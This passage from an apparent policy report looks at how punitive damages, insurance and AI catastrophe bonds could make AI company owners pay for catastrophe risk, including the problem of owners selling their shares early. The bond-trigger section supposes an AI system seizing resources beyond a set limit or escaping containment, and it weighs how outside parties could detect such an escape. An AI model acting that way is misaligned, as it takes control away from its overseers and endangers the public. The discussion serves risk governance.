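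American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far these damages can exceed ordinary compensation. The Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be acceptable. The $81 billion in the clinical trial example is 810 times the patients' losses. Weil told Filan that he didn't expect courts to adopt his proposal, though state legislatures could remove the need to prove recklessness. According to Harvard College (2026), he was still promoting the proposal in February 2026, along with a requirement that developers of more dangerous models carry more insurance.

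Shareholdings could also bias the evidence in such a trial. Ramakrishnan suspects that many independent experts still own shares or options in the AI companies where they used to work. An expert with $5 million of shares would lose about $405,000 if her testimony helped win an award that took 8.1% of the company's value. If she had sold her shares, she could give her honest estimate without losing money. A longer lock-up would therefore make it harder to find impartial witnesses.

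### Bringing the cost forward with insurance

Owners bear damages only after something has gone wrong, whereas insurance premiums are due beforehand. Trout cites research finding that managers stay in their posts for only a few years, so most of them would leave before having to answer for a very rare accident. Rising premiums would make them pay for part of that risk while they were still in charge. He adds that reducing smaller catastrophes should reduce extinction risk only to the extent that the two are correlated. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund his research.

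Lower insurance premiums would save a company little compared with the cost of the containment programme. Trout puts the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company at about $20 billion. A fair premium for that cover, at a 4% chance of ruin, would be $800 million. If the programme halved the chance, it would save $400 million, a tenth of the $4 billion gap that keeps owners who sell half from paying for it. Some underwriters also think short-term, selling policies now and leaving the losses to their successors.

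Based on the record of cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that making developers pay for any harm is the most effective way to make AI safer (*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, 2025).

### AI catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest in return for covering the damage from a specified disaster, could also make AI companies pay up front for risks that insurers won't take on. Under a proposal in AI Frontiers, an AI company would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bonds and keep the investors' money in safe assets. Daniel Reti, who made the proposal, runs a start-up that measures AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers author page, so he would probably gain from such a market.

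Reti assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand interest of 10% to 14% for taking the risk. A $100 million bond would cost the company $10 million to $14 million a year. Independent assessors would score each company's safety, and companies with worse scores would pay higher interest. Because the extra interest is due every year, an owner who plans to sell soon would bear some of the cost of carelessness before any disaster.

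The incentive depends on that yearly charge. When a disaster triggers the bond, investors pay for damage the company would otherwise have to pay for, so owners who still hold shares lose less than they would without the bond. If the interest rate didn't depend on safety, the bond would weaken their reason to be careful.

The bond market would change the decision about the containment programme only if it were far larger than Reti expects. If the programme halved the expected loss, the same pricing would cut the interest rate to between 5% and 7%. The company would then need $57 billion to $80 billion of bonds to save $4 billion in one year, enough to win over the owners who will sell half. Reti estimates that five developers might start with $350 million to $500 million of bonds between them, growing to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

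Owners who plan to sell also need only a good score, even if the model is unsafe. If assessors can't tell a lasting repair from a temporary one, owners will get the same discount for less money by making the temporary one.

#### What the trigger would need to be

Investors can't use these bonds to price the risk of extinction, because extinction would make bonds and cash equally useless to them. The trigger therefore has to be a disaster that people survive and that leaves banks able to make payments. The bonds can lower the risk of extinction only if preventing this smaller disaster requires precautions that also help prevent extinction.

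| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback | Effect of owners' early sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damages awarded by a court | Establishes who was responsible | May take years | Owners may have sold long before the award |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system seizing resources above a set limit | Pays quickly | Hard to choose an event that reliably marks a catastrophe | More owners still hold shares when it happens |
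| Total AI losses across the industry | Avoids disputes over which company was to blame | Careful companies share the cost of careless ones | Even owners who keep their shares gain less from their own company's care |

An AI system getting out of control seems the most useful trigger for reducing extinction risk, because preventing it requires containment and monitoring. A trigger based on copyright awards would mostly encourage companies to buy licences. But if only the company's own logs recorded an escape, owners about to sell would have a reason not to report it. Someone outside the company, such as its cloud provider, would have to be able to detect the escape.

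Reti suggests combining triggers, so that a technical failure would move the money into a holding account and a court would later decide whether to release it. That would record the failure quickly, perhaps before many owners had sold, while leaving the court to decide blame.

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes similar bonds for today's AI systems, with higher interest for riskier ones. The proposal leaves out extinction risk, so the bonds would reduce it only through precautions that also help prevent extinction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists several possible ways to cover a loss of control, including catastrophe bonds, government guarantees and a mutual insurer owned by the developers.

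All these schemes need data on past losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the lack of such data the core difficulty in insuring AI. If the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, Reti would take it as a sign that the danger is greater than developers had assumed, but investors might refuse to buy only because they had nothing to base a price on. Reports of small failures would gradually supply this data. Owners who plan to sell their stakes soon have a reason to withhold those reports, since news of a failure would lower the price they get.
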